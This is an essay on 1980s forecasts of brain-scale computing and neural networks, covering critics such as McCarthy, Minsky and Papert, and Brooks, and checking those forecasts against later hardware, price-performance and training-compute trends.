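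Even a machine with the right hardware and initial structure would need teaching. Waltz suggested that this might take as long as the twenty years a person needs to grow up, and that researchers would probably have to try more than once. If it took twenty years, a first attempt begun in 2017 would end in 2037.

Twenty years at Schwartz's 10^18 operations a second comes to about 6 × 10^26 operations, a rough allowance for training compute. A machine 20 times as fast could finish the same training in one year if the experience could be recorded and played back at that speed. At Waltz's growth rate, such a machine would arrive a little over four years after the slower one.

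### Jastrow, de Garis and Kurzweil

Other writers made similar forecasts, with dates from the 1990s to the 2010s. Some more or less equated a machine as large as the brain with an intelligent one, while others gave separate dates for the two.

| Forecast | What would match the brain | Date for the hardware | When the machine would be intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jastrow, late 1970s | Compactness and reasoning power | 1990s | At the same time |
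| Waltz, 1988 | Bits processed per second; memory | 2012; 2017 | Well beyond 2017 |
| de Garis, 1989 | Number of artificial neurons | Within one human generation, or about 2009 to 2019 | Brainlike use of the hardware within two generations, or about 2029 to 2049 |
| Kurzweil, 1992 | Connections calculated per second; memory | 2012; 2019 | No date given |

Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was the earliest and most optimistic of the four. In a late-1970s *Time* essay, *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, he wrote that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946. He expected silicon intelligence to "begin to match" the human brain in the 1990s, and "ultra-intelligent machines" to be working by then alongside the best human minds on serious problems.

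At Jastrow's rate of tenfold every eight years, computers would improve only a few hundredfold between the late 1970s and the late 1990s, so his forecast required the computers of the 1970s to be within a factor of a few hundred of the brain already. By Waltz's figures, a much later machine still fell short of the brain by a factor of four million, a gap that would take 53 years to close at Jastrow's rate.

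Jastrow developed the idea in his book *The Enchanted Loom* (1981). According to The New York Review of Books, he argued that size had been the only obstacle. A vacuum-tube computer would have to be several times larger than New York to match even an australopithecine, an early relative of humans, but miniaturisation had removed that limit. He held that enough hardware would by itself produce intelligence, and he did not explain how anyone would program or train the machine.

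In *What If AI Succeeds?*, Hugo de Garis (1989) distinguished more clearly than anyone else between when the hardware would exist and when researchers would know how to use it. He predicted that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons within one human generation, and that researchers would find out how to use them "in brainlike ways" within two. The years in the table assume that a generation lasts 20 to 30 years. On that assumption, he expected the second date to come at least ten years after the first, and probably more like 25. Neuron count is also a loose measure of hardware, because it leaves out how many connections each neuron has and how often it has to update them.

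The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the forecast most closely related to neural networks, though slightly later. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil (1992) wrote that simulated networks were limited by the number of connections a computer could process in real time and by the size of its memory. He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. The Ricoh RN100, a computer with special circuits for neural networks, processed 128 million connections a second, which made it about 150 million times slower than his estimate for the brain.

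Kurzweil expected a "personal neural computer" to close this gap in 20 years, by 2012. That takes 27 doublings, or one every nine months. He got this rate from Moore's law, which he defined as a doubling in both speed and density every 18 months. He argued that every 18 months a neural computer would have twice as many processing elements, each running twice as fast, so its total power would increase fourfold. As support, he cited a new Ricoh model that was 12 times faster than the version from two years earlier.

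Two years of data from one product line is weak evidence for a trend that has to last twenty years. Moravec and others had treated 18 months as the doubling time for a computer's total power at a given price, including any gains from extra components. At that rate, Kurzweil's machine would arrive in about 2033 instead of 2012. For memory, Kurzweil allowed 27 years without the fourfold multiplication, which gave 2019.

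Like Waltz, Kurzweil warned that speed and memory would not automatically produce human-level intelligence. The organisation of the network was at least as important, and the network would then have to learn, which takes a person a couple of decades. He suggested scanning the brain to copy its design. In his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he had predicted that a computer would convincingly pass the Turing test, conversing so well that people can't tell it from a human, between 2020 and 2070. That range starts soon after his hardware dates and ends half a century after them.

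### A forecast that neural networks would work by 2020?

Nobody in the 1980s seems to have predicted that neural networks would become practical in about 2020, once computers were fast enough. Several forecasts came close in some respects. Waltz discussed neural networks at length and gave dates of 2012 and 2017, but those dates were for hardware, and he expected the useful programs to come much later. De Garis predicted when people would learn to use huge numbers of artificial neurons, but his estimate of two generations points to the 2030s or 2040s.

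Kurzweil came closest to saying that only hardware was missing. He wrote that in many areas, such as speech recognition, suitable algorithms already existed and were "just waiting for more powerful computers". But he was writing in 1992, he didn't say that these algorithms were neural networks, and he gave no year in which they would start to work.

Some neural-network specialists were more cautious than the hardware forecasters. In the same issue of *Daedalus*, Cowan and Sharp reviewed the field's progress in *Neural Nets and Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that there was "still a very long way to go" before anyone could build a truly intelligent robot. They gave no date. They pointed out that methods that work on small problems often fail on larger versions, and that every successful network so far had relied on a designer who understood the task in advance.

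The clearest statement that neural networks needed only more scale came in 2016, when Hillis recalled believing in the early days that scale was the problem. He said that even his own machine had turned out to be too slow. But he was speaking after neural networks had succeeded, and he didn't claim to have predicted when they would.

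## The opposing views: networks already useful, or ideas still missing

People disagreed with the hardware forecasts for two opposite reasons. Many who worked on neural networks thought their programs were useful already, or would be within about five years, long before a computer could match the brain. Others thought the main obstacle was a lack of ideas, which faster computers could not make up for.

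### The DARPA study

In October 1987 DARPA began a five-month review of neural networks. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) contains the results. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had built neural networks in the early 1960s, directed the review, and David Waltz sat on one of its panels. The panels heard from the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job.

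The panels collected 77 applications and examined 11 of them closely. They counted four of the 11 as being in practical use:

- A network from the company Nestor assessed loan applications, and spotted bad risks as well as the best human loan officer.
- GTE was installing a network in a light-bulb factory to stop the production line when sensor readings suggested a fault.
- Intel sold a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words.
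- Nearly all long-distance telephone systems used a device with a single artificial neuron to stabilise voice signals.

Some of the experimental networks also did well. One learned to distinguish a rock from a metal cylinder on the sea floor by sonar. After training on 104 echoes, it classified another 104 with 90% accuracy, which compared well with human operators and conventional programs. Another network, which classified vowels, made as many errors as the best conventional method. So, to answer Feynman's last question, other techniques often did about as well.

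The four applications in use ran on personal computers, and existing machines could easily handle the rest. Even so, the panels concluded that hardware was holding back important applications, and warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". They plausibly blamed a lack of funding for the small scale of existing work, but that small scale left them with little evidence that larger networks would be more useful. They also acknowledged that researchers knew too little about how training time grows when a network is enlarged for a real-world problem.

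The panels measured speed by the number of connections a machine could process each second.

| System | Connections per second |
|---|---|
| VAX minicomputer | 100,000 |
| Sun 3 workstation | 250,000 |
| Connection Machine with 65,536 processors | 13 million |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 50 million |
| MX-1/16, an experimental machine (projected) | 120 million |
| Fly | 1 billion |
| Proposed technology, by about 1994 | 1 trillion |
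| Human brain | 10,000 trillion |

Better programming could change these figures considerably. Zhang and colleagues' program ran on the Connection Machine at 14 times the speed in the table.

The projection of a trillion connections a second within five or six years was extremely ambitious. Even starting from the MX-1/16, speed would have had to double about every five months, while Waltz's forecast assumed one doubling a year. The panels were relying on new kinds of chip, including analog ones, which represent weights and signals as continuous electrical quantities instead of binary numbers. They expected no major hardware bottleneck during those years if development was balanced between speed and memory.

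The proposed machines would still have been 10,000 times slower than the brain. The panels gave no date for closing that gap. If speed doubled every 18 months from 1994, closing it would take another 20 years, until about 2014, close to the dates the hardware forecasters gave. Unlike those forecasters, the panels expected important applications long before then.

DARPA's study recommended spending $400 million on neural networks over eight years, according to a February 1989 article by Naomi Freundlich, reprinted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. That would have made it one of the agency's largest programmes. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in November 1988 DARPA announced $33 million over 17 months, and planned to look at the results before deciding whether to spend more. That is about $23 million a year, less than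 half the recommended rate.

### Start-ups and special chips

Freundlich reported that more than 100 companies were working on neural networks, including IBM, AT&T and Fujitsu. Nestor had developed networks to verify signatures, read handwritten numbers on cheques, screen mortgage applications and detect abnormal heart rates. Another network could identify 11 types of aircraft from any angle. Hecht-Nielsen Neurocomputer, a San Diego start-up, sold circuit boards that plugged into a personal computer and ran simulated networks.

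Some companies were building networks directly in silicon. A group at Bell Laboratories had made an experimental chip with 54 simple processors. *Neural Network Chips* (1988), from the same laboratory, says in its abstract that the effectiveness of neural networks "largely hinges" on whether they can run efficiently on parallel hardware. In 1989 Intel introduced the 80170, or ETANN, one of the first neural-network chips on the market. According to The Chip Letter's *John C. Dvorak on Intel's First Neural Network Chip*, it had 64 analog neurons and 10,240 connections. A single chip was too small to run NETtalk.

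Dvorak, a columnist for *PC Magazine*, visited the chip's developers, who told him that nobody at Intel knew "what to make of this thing". He reported that the chip had reached the theoretical intelligence of a cockroach, and advised readers not to miss out on the technology.

Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon told Freundlich that building a special chip for just one network could take two or three years, while a simulation let researchers try different designs before committing to one. The consultant Tom Schwartz estimated that 99% of what people called neural networks were simulations on conventional processors. A chip therefore had to be much faster than an ordinary computer to justify the time spent building it, and ordinary computers kept improving.

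Freundlich also reported the boldest near-term forecast, which came from DARPA. The agency expected that in five years neural networks could approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system, making them capable of detecting stealth aircraft and watching battlefields. Craig Fields, its deputy director of research, pointed out that bees can evade attackers and choose routes and targets. But the forecast was about size, and a network with as many connections as a bee's nervous system could do these things only if somebody found the right weights.

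### McCarthy and the missing theory

John McCarthy thought that computers had been fast enough for a long time. Moravec recalled him joking that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs from "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy (2007) still held this view in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*. He acknowledged that some people thought AI required much faster computers as well as new ideas, but he believed the computers of 30 years before would have been enough "if only we knew how to program them". Those were machines of the 1970s or earlier, and Moravec estimated in 1988 that the ones in AI laboratories were ten million times too slow.

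This position is easier to defend than that figure makes it look. A program that took a week to produce one thought as good as a person's would be useless in practice, but it would show that somebody understood intelligence. Nobody in 1988 had a program that could do this at any speed. If researchers don't know what to program, a faster computer won't give them the right answer.

Moravec's slow experiments with robot vision suggest one reply to McCarthy, that researchers may need fast computers to discover a program that would run on a slow one. Neural networks suggest another, because they learn a task without anyone having to write down how to do it. If learning works well enough, computing power can replace some of the theory that McCarthy thought was missing. In 1988, people disagreed about whether it could do so beyond small tasks.

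McCarthy was also sceptical of special machines. In *What is artificial intelligence?* he observed that people who invent an alternative to the computer usually simulate it on a computer and then come to doubt that it is worth building. Companies had spent many billions of dollars making ordinary computers faster, so a rival design would have to be very fast to compete.

### Minsky and Papert on small problems

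In 1988 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both of MIT, published an expanded edition of their book on the neural networks of the 1960s, with a new chapter on connectionism. They objected that success on small problems does not show that a method will work on large ones, and thought enthusiasts were repeating an old mistake.

Minsky and Papert (1969) had complained in *Perceptrons* that computer scientists knew very little about "how much computation a job should require". Nobody could prove how many multiplications were needed even to solve a set of linear equations, a standard task throughout science. They decided to study a simple machine thoroughly enough to prove what it could and couldn't do. Their perceptron has many detectors, each of which tests for a feature in a picture, and it outputs yes if the weighted sum of their results exceeds a threshold.

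One of their theorems concerns perceptrons whose detectors each see only a small patch of the picture. No such perceptron can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take a long figure that is in two pieces. Choose it so that a certain change at the left end joins the pieces, a certain change at the right end also joins them, and making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces again.
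2. The perceptron must say no to the original figure, so its total is below the threshold.
3. It must say yes after the change on the left, so that change raises the total past the threshold. The change on the right must do the same.
4. No detector sees both ends, so making both changes raises the total by the sum of the two increases. The perceptron says yes, which is wrong.

This is conclusive for these perceptrons but doesn't apply to networks with hidden units, which can combine evidence from both ends. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, acknowledged that people had read the book as proof that neural networks were finished, when it had shown "something much less than this". He also admitted that there was some hostility behind the original research, which came from his view that money and effort were going into misleading attempts at practical applications.

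Connectionists had since overcome a simple version of the same difficulty. In an experiment from *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a network with hidden units learned to detect whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, were different. A perceptron without hidden units can't do this, because changing either input reverses the answer and changing both restores it. The network succeeded after 2,232 presentations of the four possible combinations. Papert asked whether people should be impressed that it had learned at all, or that it had learned so slowly.

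He chose to study the tasks instead of judging the machine. A small perceptron can easily distinguish triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn to tell whether a figure is in one piece. He wanted a theory that would explain such differences and predict which tasks a network would learn quickly.

### What a thousandfold faster computer would gain

Enlarging Papert's example shows why growth in learning time matters so much. Two inputs are different when the number of ones is odd, and a network could also be asked whether the number of ones is odd among 10, 20 or 30 inputs. Each extra input doubles the number of possible combinations. The original network saw each of its four combinations 558 times. Suppose, purely for illustration, that larger networks also need to see every combination 558 times, and that a computer can handle 1,000 presentations a second.

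| Inputs | Possible combinations | Training time | Time on a computer 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| 20 | About 1 million | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 19 years | 7 days |

In a week, the original computer can learn the 20-input task and the faster one can learn the 30-input task. If computer speed doubles every two years, every 20 years of hardware improvement adds only ten inputs. Even this calculation understates the time needed, since it ignores the extra time that a larger network needs for each presentation.

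How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly training time grows with the size of the network. By Hinton's rough estimate, a computer 1,000 times faster can train a network ten times as large. If training time rose only in direct proportion to the number of weights, the network could be 1,000 times as large.

Deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even is also an unusually hard task to learn, because changing any single input reverses the answer. Many useful tasks have regularities that let a network learn from a small sample. NETtalk's seven-letter window could hold about 17 billion combinations of symbols, most of which never occur in English. The network learned from roughly 5,000 of these windows and got most phonemes right in new text. This is good evidence against assuming that every task is as hard as the odd-or-even one. It doesn't show how training time would grow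 for vision or continuous speech, which nobody had measured on a large scale by 1988.

Besides his objection about training time, Papert doubted that one mechanism could explain all kinds of thinking, so he didn't expect either neural networks or rule-based programs to win. He said connectionists who moved from small groups of simulated neurons to theories of the whole mind were like someone trying to explain a tiger's stripes by studying how life began. By this argument, even a network that read text successfully would be little evidence that the same method could play chess or hold a conversation.

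Minsky and Papert's argument continued to interest neural-network researchers. The machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou first read *Perceptrons* in the late 1980s. In his foreword to the reissue of the 1988 expanded edition (Bottou, 2017), he explained that he went back to the book to find out what Minsky and Papert had understood about why neural-network research kept dying out.

### Brooks on hype

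Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought neural networks were the latest in a series of AI fashions. In *AI*, a column for the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*, Brooks (1988) wrote that factory robots and expert systems had both raised great expectations, then proved useful in more modest ways. Now entrepreneurs were "cranking out" business plans for neural networks, which had rarely gone beyond computer simulations.

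Brooks agreed that much faster computers would make neural networks more widely useful than they had been in the 1960s. But he doubted that intelligence had a single key. He expected researchers to work out its many simpler processes one at a time, each bringing a burst of excitement and then a smaller practical success.

As a warning, Brooks mentioned a distinguished Stanford professor who had predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English. In a 2025 commentary, Brooks identified the professor as Widrow, the director of the DARPA study, and admitted that he had exaggerated the prediction. Widrow had written that people would teach his machine "with the language of men", which Brooks had taken to mean conversation in English. Widrow's machine had 102 weights at the time, and he planned to expand it to 1,500.

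Brooks thought in 2025 that Widrow had been right about the direction but had no grounds for expecting quick success. By his account, success took decades of research by thousands of people, and more than a billion times as many weights as Widrow planned. He said much the same about Edmund Berkeley, who in 1949 had imagined machines working as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks counted the first two as achieved, on computers about 100 billion times faster at multiplication than those Berkeley knew. He credited both the hardware and more than fifty years of AI research, so his examples don't support the view that only one of them mattered.

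### Predictions for 1990 to 2020

Only the DARPA study and Freundlich's article gave dates for their expectations. The critics gave no dates, but their arguments imply what should happen as computers get faster.

| Position | What should happen between 1990 and 2020 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA study and the start-ups | Hardware for a trillion connections a second by about 1994; important uses in vision, speech and robotics soon afterwards, given enough funding | The hardware or the applications arrive much later |
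| McCarthy | Faster computers alone don't produce intelligence; after the theoretical breakthroughs, a 1970s computer is enough | Old methods succeed mainly because computers are faster |
| Minsky and Papert | Networks do well at some tasks, but become impractically slow to train on larger versions of others; no single mechanism suits everything | One general method keeps improving across very different tasks as it grows |
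| Brooks | Excitement, disappointment and modest successes, as researchers solve separate parts of intelligence | A single method solves many of those parts at once |

The DARPA panels and the hardware forecasters could both be right, because a network can read cheques long before a computer matches the brain. McCarthy's view conflicts more directly with the idea that faster hardware would make neural networks work. The fairest test of those two views would be to run a learning method from the 1980s, essentially unchanged, on a computer a million times faster. If it then did things that had been impossible in 1988, McCarthy would have been wrong about the importance of speed. If it did so only after researchers had changed the method substantially or supplied far more examples, neither side would have been entirely right.

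## Did the computing power arrive on schedule?

The supercomputer Moravec forecast arrived about six years early, and the one Waltz forecast arrived more than a decade late. Checking either date requires a price, a speed and a decision about what counts as an operation. Supercomputer rankings use Linpack, a test of how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Computers can usually do more operations a second on shorter numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares chips by their 32-bit speed, but notes that AI training now typically uses less precise and faster arithmetic. Manufacturers also quote a peak speed, which a chip would reach only if all its arithmetic circuits worked without pausing.

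### Moravec's two machines

Moravec's target was 10 trillion operations a second for $10 million before 2010. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple Power Mac G5 computers into a cluster. It ranked third on TOP500, the list of the world's fastest supercomputers, with a Linpack speed of 10.28 trillion operations a second and a peak of 17.6 trillion.

Reports of the price differ, but all are well below $10 million. R&D World's *Virginia Tech Builds 10 TeraFlop Computer* (2003) gives $5.2 million, The Vindicator's *Super bargain* (2003) gives about $7 million, and Moravec later remembered it as about $6 million. Inflation makes the result even more favourable, since $10 million in 1988 was worth about $15 million in 2003.

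The cluster was unusually cheap because it used mass-produced computers. R&D World put its price at less than a tenth of the average for comparable systems, so a typical machine of that speed cost more than $50 million. If prices halved every 18 months, the price of such a machine would have fallen to $10 million around 2007, still within Moravec's deadline.

Moravec counted instructions rather than floating-point operations, but this probably doesn't make his forecast look more accurate than it was, because one floating-point operation usually does at least as much work as one instruction. Nagle (1990), in *Building a brain, revisited*, used a lower target of 1.6 trillion floating-point operations a second. He got it by reading Moravec's figure as 10^14 bits a second and counting 64 bits for each operation. About 7,800 copies of a chip that Motorola had just announced would have met that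 target in 1990.

The $1,000 personal computer was forecast to arrive by 2030. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card for video games, went on sale in 2017 for $699 and had a peak speed of 11.3 trillion 32-bit operations a second. The rest of a computer would probably have brought the total above $1,000, but $1,000 in 1988 was equivalent to about $2,000 in 2017. The forecast computer therefore arrived about 13 years early, at least for programs that a graphics card can run efficiently.

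Moravec's 1998 forecast was harder to meet, because it required 100 trillion operations a second for $1,000 in the 2020s, but the hardware arrived roughly when he expected. In 2022 Nvidia's RTX 4090 card cost $1,599, a little less than $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It could do about 83 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and 1,320 trillion of the low-precision operations used in AI.

Moravec noted in 2004 that supercomputers above 10 trillion operations a second existed but were not available for robotics. The robot company Seegrid was using about a billion operations a second, which he called "about the brainpower of a guppy".

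### Waltz's machine

Waltz expected that by 2012, $20 million would buy a machine that processed about 7.2 × 10^19 bits a second. A fair comparison is Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that became the world's fastest in November 2012. The laboratory's *ORNL Supercomputer Named World's Most Powerful* (2012) gives its peak speed as above 20 petaflops, or 20 × 10^15 operations a second. TOP500's *No. 1 system in November 2012* gives a peak of more than 27 petaflops and a Linpack speed of 17.6 petaflops. Space.com's *'World's Fastest Supercomputer' Crowned in US* puts the cost at $100 million.

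1. For $20 million, a buyer could get the equivalent of one-fifth of Titan, with a peak speed of 5.4 petaflops.
2. At 64 bits per operation, that is about 3.5 × 10^17 bits a second.
3. Waltz's target was about 210 times higher. Using Titan's Linpack speed instead, the shortfall is about 320-fold.

Adjusting for inflation nearly doubles the budget and halves the shortfall. But even the whole Titan machine, which cost five times Waltz's price, would have been 40 times too slow.

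The main error was in the growth rate. Waltz had assumed that the speed $20 million could buy would double every year. It rose about 19,000-fold in 25 years, from his five Connection Machines to one-fifth of Titan. That is 14 doublings, or one every 21 months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, measures chips in almost the same unit as Waltz, multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, so $20 million bought about two-fifths of Waltz's target. If price-performance keeps growing by 49% a year, as it has since 2023, the average $20 million purchase will reach the target in spring 2028.

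Google had already reached it with its own TPU v6e chip, which the company began buying in quantity in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for this chip is 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations a second per dollar, so $20 million worth of chips would perform 7.2 × 10^19 a second. But that figure is based on the estimated price Google pays its manufacturing partners, which outside buyers can't get.

Epoch AI's prices are in 2025 dollars and cover only the chips. If servers, networking and other equipment doubled the cost of a complete machine, the average date would move from 2028 to about 2030. Adjusting for inflation moves it earlier, because $20 million in 1988 was worth about $54 million in 2025, which would have bought enough average-priced chips by the end of 2025. Depending on these choices, Waltz's date was between 12 and 18 years too early.

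### Memory

Waltz also expected 4 × 10^16 bytes of memory to cost $20 million in 2017, or 50 cents a gigabyte. Memory cost very roughly $5 to $10 a gigabyte that year, so that much would have cost $200 million to $400 million. The price per gigabyte had fallen 50,000- to 100,000-fold in thirty years, but his forecast required a millionfold fall. The price had halved about every 22 months, close to the pace at which processing speed improved.

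Waltz correctly expected disks to become affordable well before 2017. At about three cents a gigabyte, the same capacity cost roughly $1.2 million.

### The other hardware forecasts

ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, and Titan provide rough tests of the remaining forecasts.

| Forecast | Hardware expected | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Jastrow | A match for the brain in the 1990s | ASCI Red did 1.3 trillion operations a second, about an eighth of Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain |
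| Schwartz | Supercomputers no faster than about a trillion operations a second by 1998 | ASCI Red was slightly faster |
| DARPA study | A trillion connections a second by about 1994 | This takes about two trillion operations a second, more than ASCI Red could do; a single graphics card could do it by 2009 |
| de Garis | As many artificial neurons as the brain has neurons, by about 2009 to 2019 | In 2012 Titan's memory could hold 100 billion neurons with 7,000 one-byte weights each, but updating them 100 times a second would have taken five times its peak speed |
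| Kurzweil | A personal computer doing 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by 2012 | Titan was about that fast and cost $100 million |

Schwartz's caution about the next decade was more accurate than Waltz's optimism. Schwartz estimated that imitating the brain neuron by neuron would take 10^18 operations a second, and computers took much longer than a decade to reach that speed. Frontier, a supercomputer that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, passed it in 64-bit arithmetic in 2022.

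### From faster processors to more of them

Waltz had the wrong growth rate, but he correctly predicted that parallel machines would supply much of the growth. To speed up a processor, engineers had to shrink its circuits, because signals can't travel faster than light, and densely packed circuits need elaborate cooling. Waltz wrote that doubling the power of a serial computer usually more than doubled its cost. Doubling the number of processors in a parallel computer could double its power, possibly for less than twice the price, because the processors would share disks, power supplies and control circuits. He estimated that the Connection Machine already cost one-twentieth as much per unit of performance as a serial supercomputer.

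Ordinary processors kept getting faster for more than 15 years after Waltz wrote. As transistors shrank, they worked at lower voltages, so manufacturers could run them at a higher clock rate, the number of basic steps per second, without producing too much heat. By the mid-2000s, manufacturers could barely lower the voltage any further, and clock rates almost stopped rising. Virginia Tech's processors ran at 2 gigahertz in 2003, and the conventional processors in Titan ran at 2.2 gigahertz nine years later.

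Transistors continued to shrink, so more fit on each chip, and manufacturers used the extra ones to build several processor cores per chip. Virginia Tech's cluster had 2,200 cores, and Titan had 560,640. Titan paired each of its 18,688 conventional processors with a GPU.

GPUs took parallelism much further. In 2010 the Core i7-980X, a top desktop processor, did about 148 billion operations a second, while Nvidia's GTX 480 graphics card had a peak of 1.34 trillion. A conventional processor uses many of its transistors to run one varied sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU has many simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different data, much as the Connection Machine did. This design suits image processing, which applies the same calculation to millions of pixels, and it also suits neural networks.

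Chip designers later added circuits specifically for AI. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the growth in 16-bit speed to this specialised design and to better manufacturing, including higher transistor counts.

Whether the computing power arrived on schedule depends on the type of processor, because Amdahl's law still applied and programs that run mostly in sequence gained little from GPUs. Moravec's $1,000 machine, capable of 10 trillion operations a second, arrived early if a graphics card counts, but an ordinary desktop processor of 2017 could not reach that speed.

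### How fast price-performance grew

Most measurements since the mid-2000s give a longer doubling time than the 18 months in Moravec's 1988 forecast.

| What the study measured | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 470 GPU models, operations per second per dollar | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years |
| GPUs common in machine-learning research, same measure | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years |
| AI chips weighted by spending, bit-operations per second per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

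The GPU figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, as summarised by Hyperbolic, a company that sells computing services. The study lists earlier estimates of how long price-performance takes to double, ranging from 2.3 to 4.4 years.

The most recent figure is based on only three years of uneven progress. According to Epoch AI, price-performance grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, which includes Moravec's 18 months.

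A comparison over nine years gives much the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 cost 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 after inflation, but was about 200 times as powerful. It therefore provided about 37 times as much computing power per dollar, equivalent to a doubling every 1.7 years.

The choice of unit also affects these results. If a new chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, its speed doubles in operations per second but stays the same in bit-operations per second. Neural networks often work well with short numbers, so the bit-operation measure can understate the practical gain for them. The choice of unit also partly explains why Moravec's $1,000 machine was so early. Its price appears to have fallen more than 7,000-fold in the 14 years after the Virginia Tech cluster, but the cluster's figure is a measured speed with 64-bit numbers, while the graphics card's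 is a peak speed with 32-bit numbers.

### Larger budgets

The forecasts calculated how much computing power a fixed budget would buy as prices fell. Since about 2012, the computing power used to train the largest neural networks has grown far faster than a fixed budget would allow. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for notable AI models has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

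The table starts from AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained in 2012. The fourth column shows how much training compute AlexNet's budget would have bought in later years if compute per dollar had doubled every two years.

| Model | Date | Training compute, in operations | With AlexNet's budget | Actual compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
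| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1,300 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^18 | 46,000 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2.2 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^19 | 13 million |

Training compute rose about a billionfold in less than 13 years, and better price-performance accounts for a factor of less than 100. AlexNet ran on only two gaming GPUs, so using it as the starting point makes the multiples larger. Newer models also gained from faster low-precision arithmetic, but most of the difference must come from using more chips and running them for longer.

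The annual growth rates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) are consistent with this. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two rates gives 5.2, close to the growth in training compute.

Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found slower growth in costs, 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They projected that at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. For GPT-4 and Gemini, they estimated that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars. The chips alone therefore cost at least as much as Waltz's whole machine, even though the estimate covers only the share of the hardware's lifetime used for that training run.

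Longer training also increased the total computation used, without requiring faster hardware. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to end in about 2027, because training a model for more than about nine months makes little economic sense. Epoch AI also found that final training runs accounted for a minority of spending on research computing at the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

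A buyer with a larger budget could have met Waltz's hardware target several years before 2028. By Epoch AI's figures, it would take about 4,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $136 million in 2023. The largest AI data centre in 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, more than 300 times Waltz's figure for one brain.

To account for a growing budget, the forecasting formula can use the doubling time of total computing power instead of price-performance. That is about five months at Epoch AI's recent rates. Waltz's original four-million-fold gap would then take a little over nine years to close, instead of 38 years with a fixed budget. But if spending had started at $20 million and grown 3.5-fold every year, it would have reached about $2 trillion by the end of that period. Budgets can grow this fast only for a limited time, so a forecaster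 in 1988 would also have had to predict when that growth would begin.

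## When neural networks succeeded, and how far off the dates were

Neural networks succeeded at different tasks in different years. They were reading bank cheques in the 1990s, won the main contests in speech and image recognition between 2009 and 2012, and could handle a wide range of language tasks by 2020. As of October 2026, people still disagree about whether any of them has human-level ability in every area. A forecast of 2012 can therefore be 16 years too late, exactly right, or at least 14 years too early, depending on which achievement counts as success.

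### Reading cheques

The lowest standard for success is a network that does one narrow job well enough for a business to pay for it. The DARPA panels found four networks in use in 1988, so on a generous reading, networks met it before most of the forecasts appeared. The Los Angeles Times article *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning* quotes Bernard Widrow, who directed the DARPA study, as saying that it might take a thousand years to build a whole brain, but that "in the next decade some useful applications will result".

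Cheque reading proved him right. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner, 1998) described a cheque-reading system built around LeNet-5, a network with about 60,000 weights that recognised handwritten characters. LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, which means it uses the same weights to look for small patterns at every position in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a loop looks like in each corner.

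On a test of 646 business cheques, the system read 82% of the amounts correctly, got 1% wrong and left the other 17% for a person. It only had to read half correctly, with a 1% error rate, to be worth buying. Banks began using it in June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day.

Not every start-up did as well from neural networks. In The Scientist's *Neural Net Scientists Take Long View*, a backer of Synaptics, then a new company in the field, admitted that "we might be too early". Synaptics later made most of its money from laptop touchpads.

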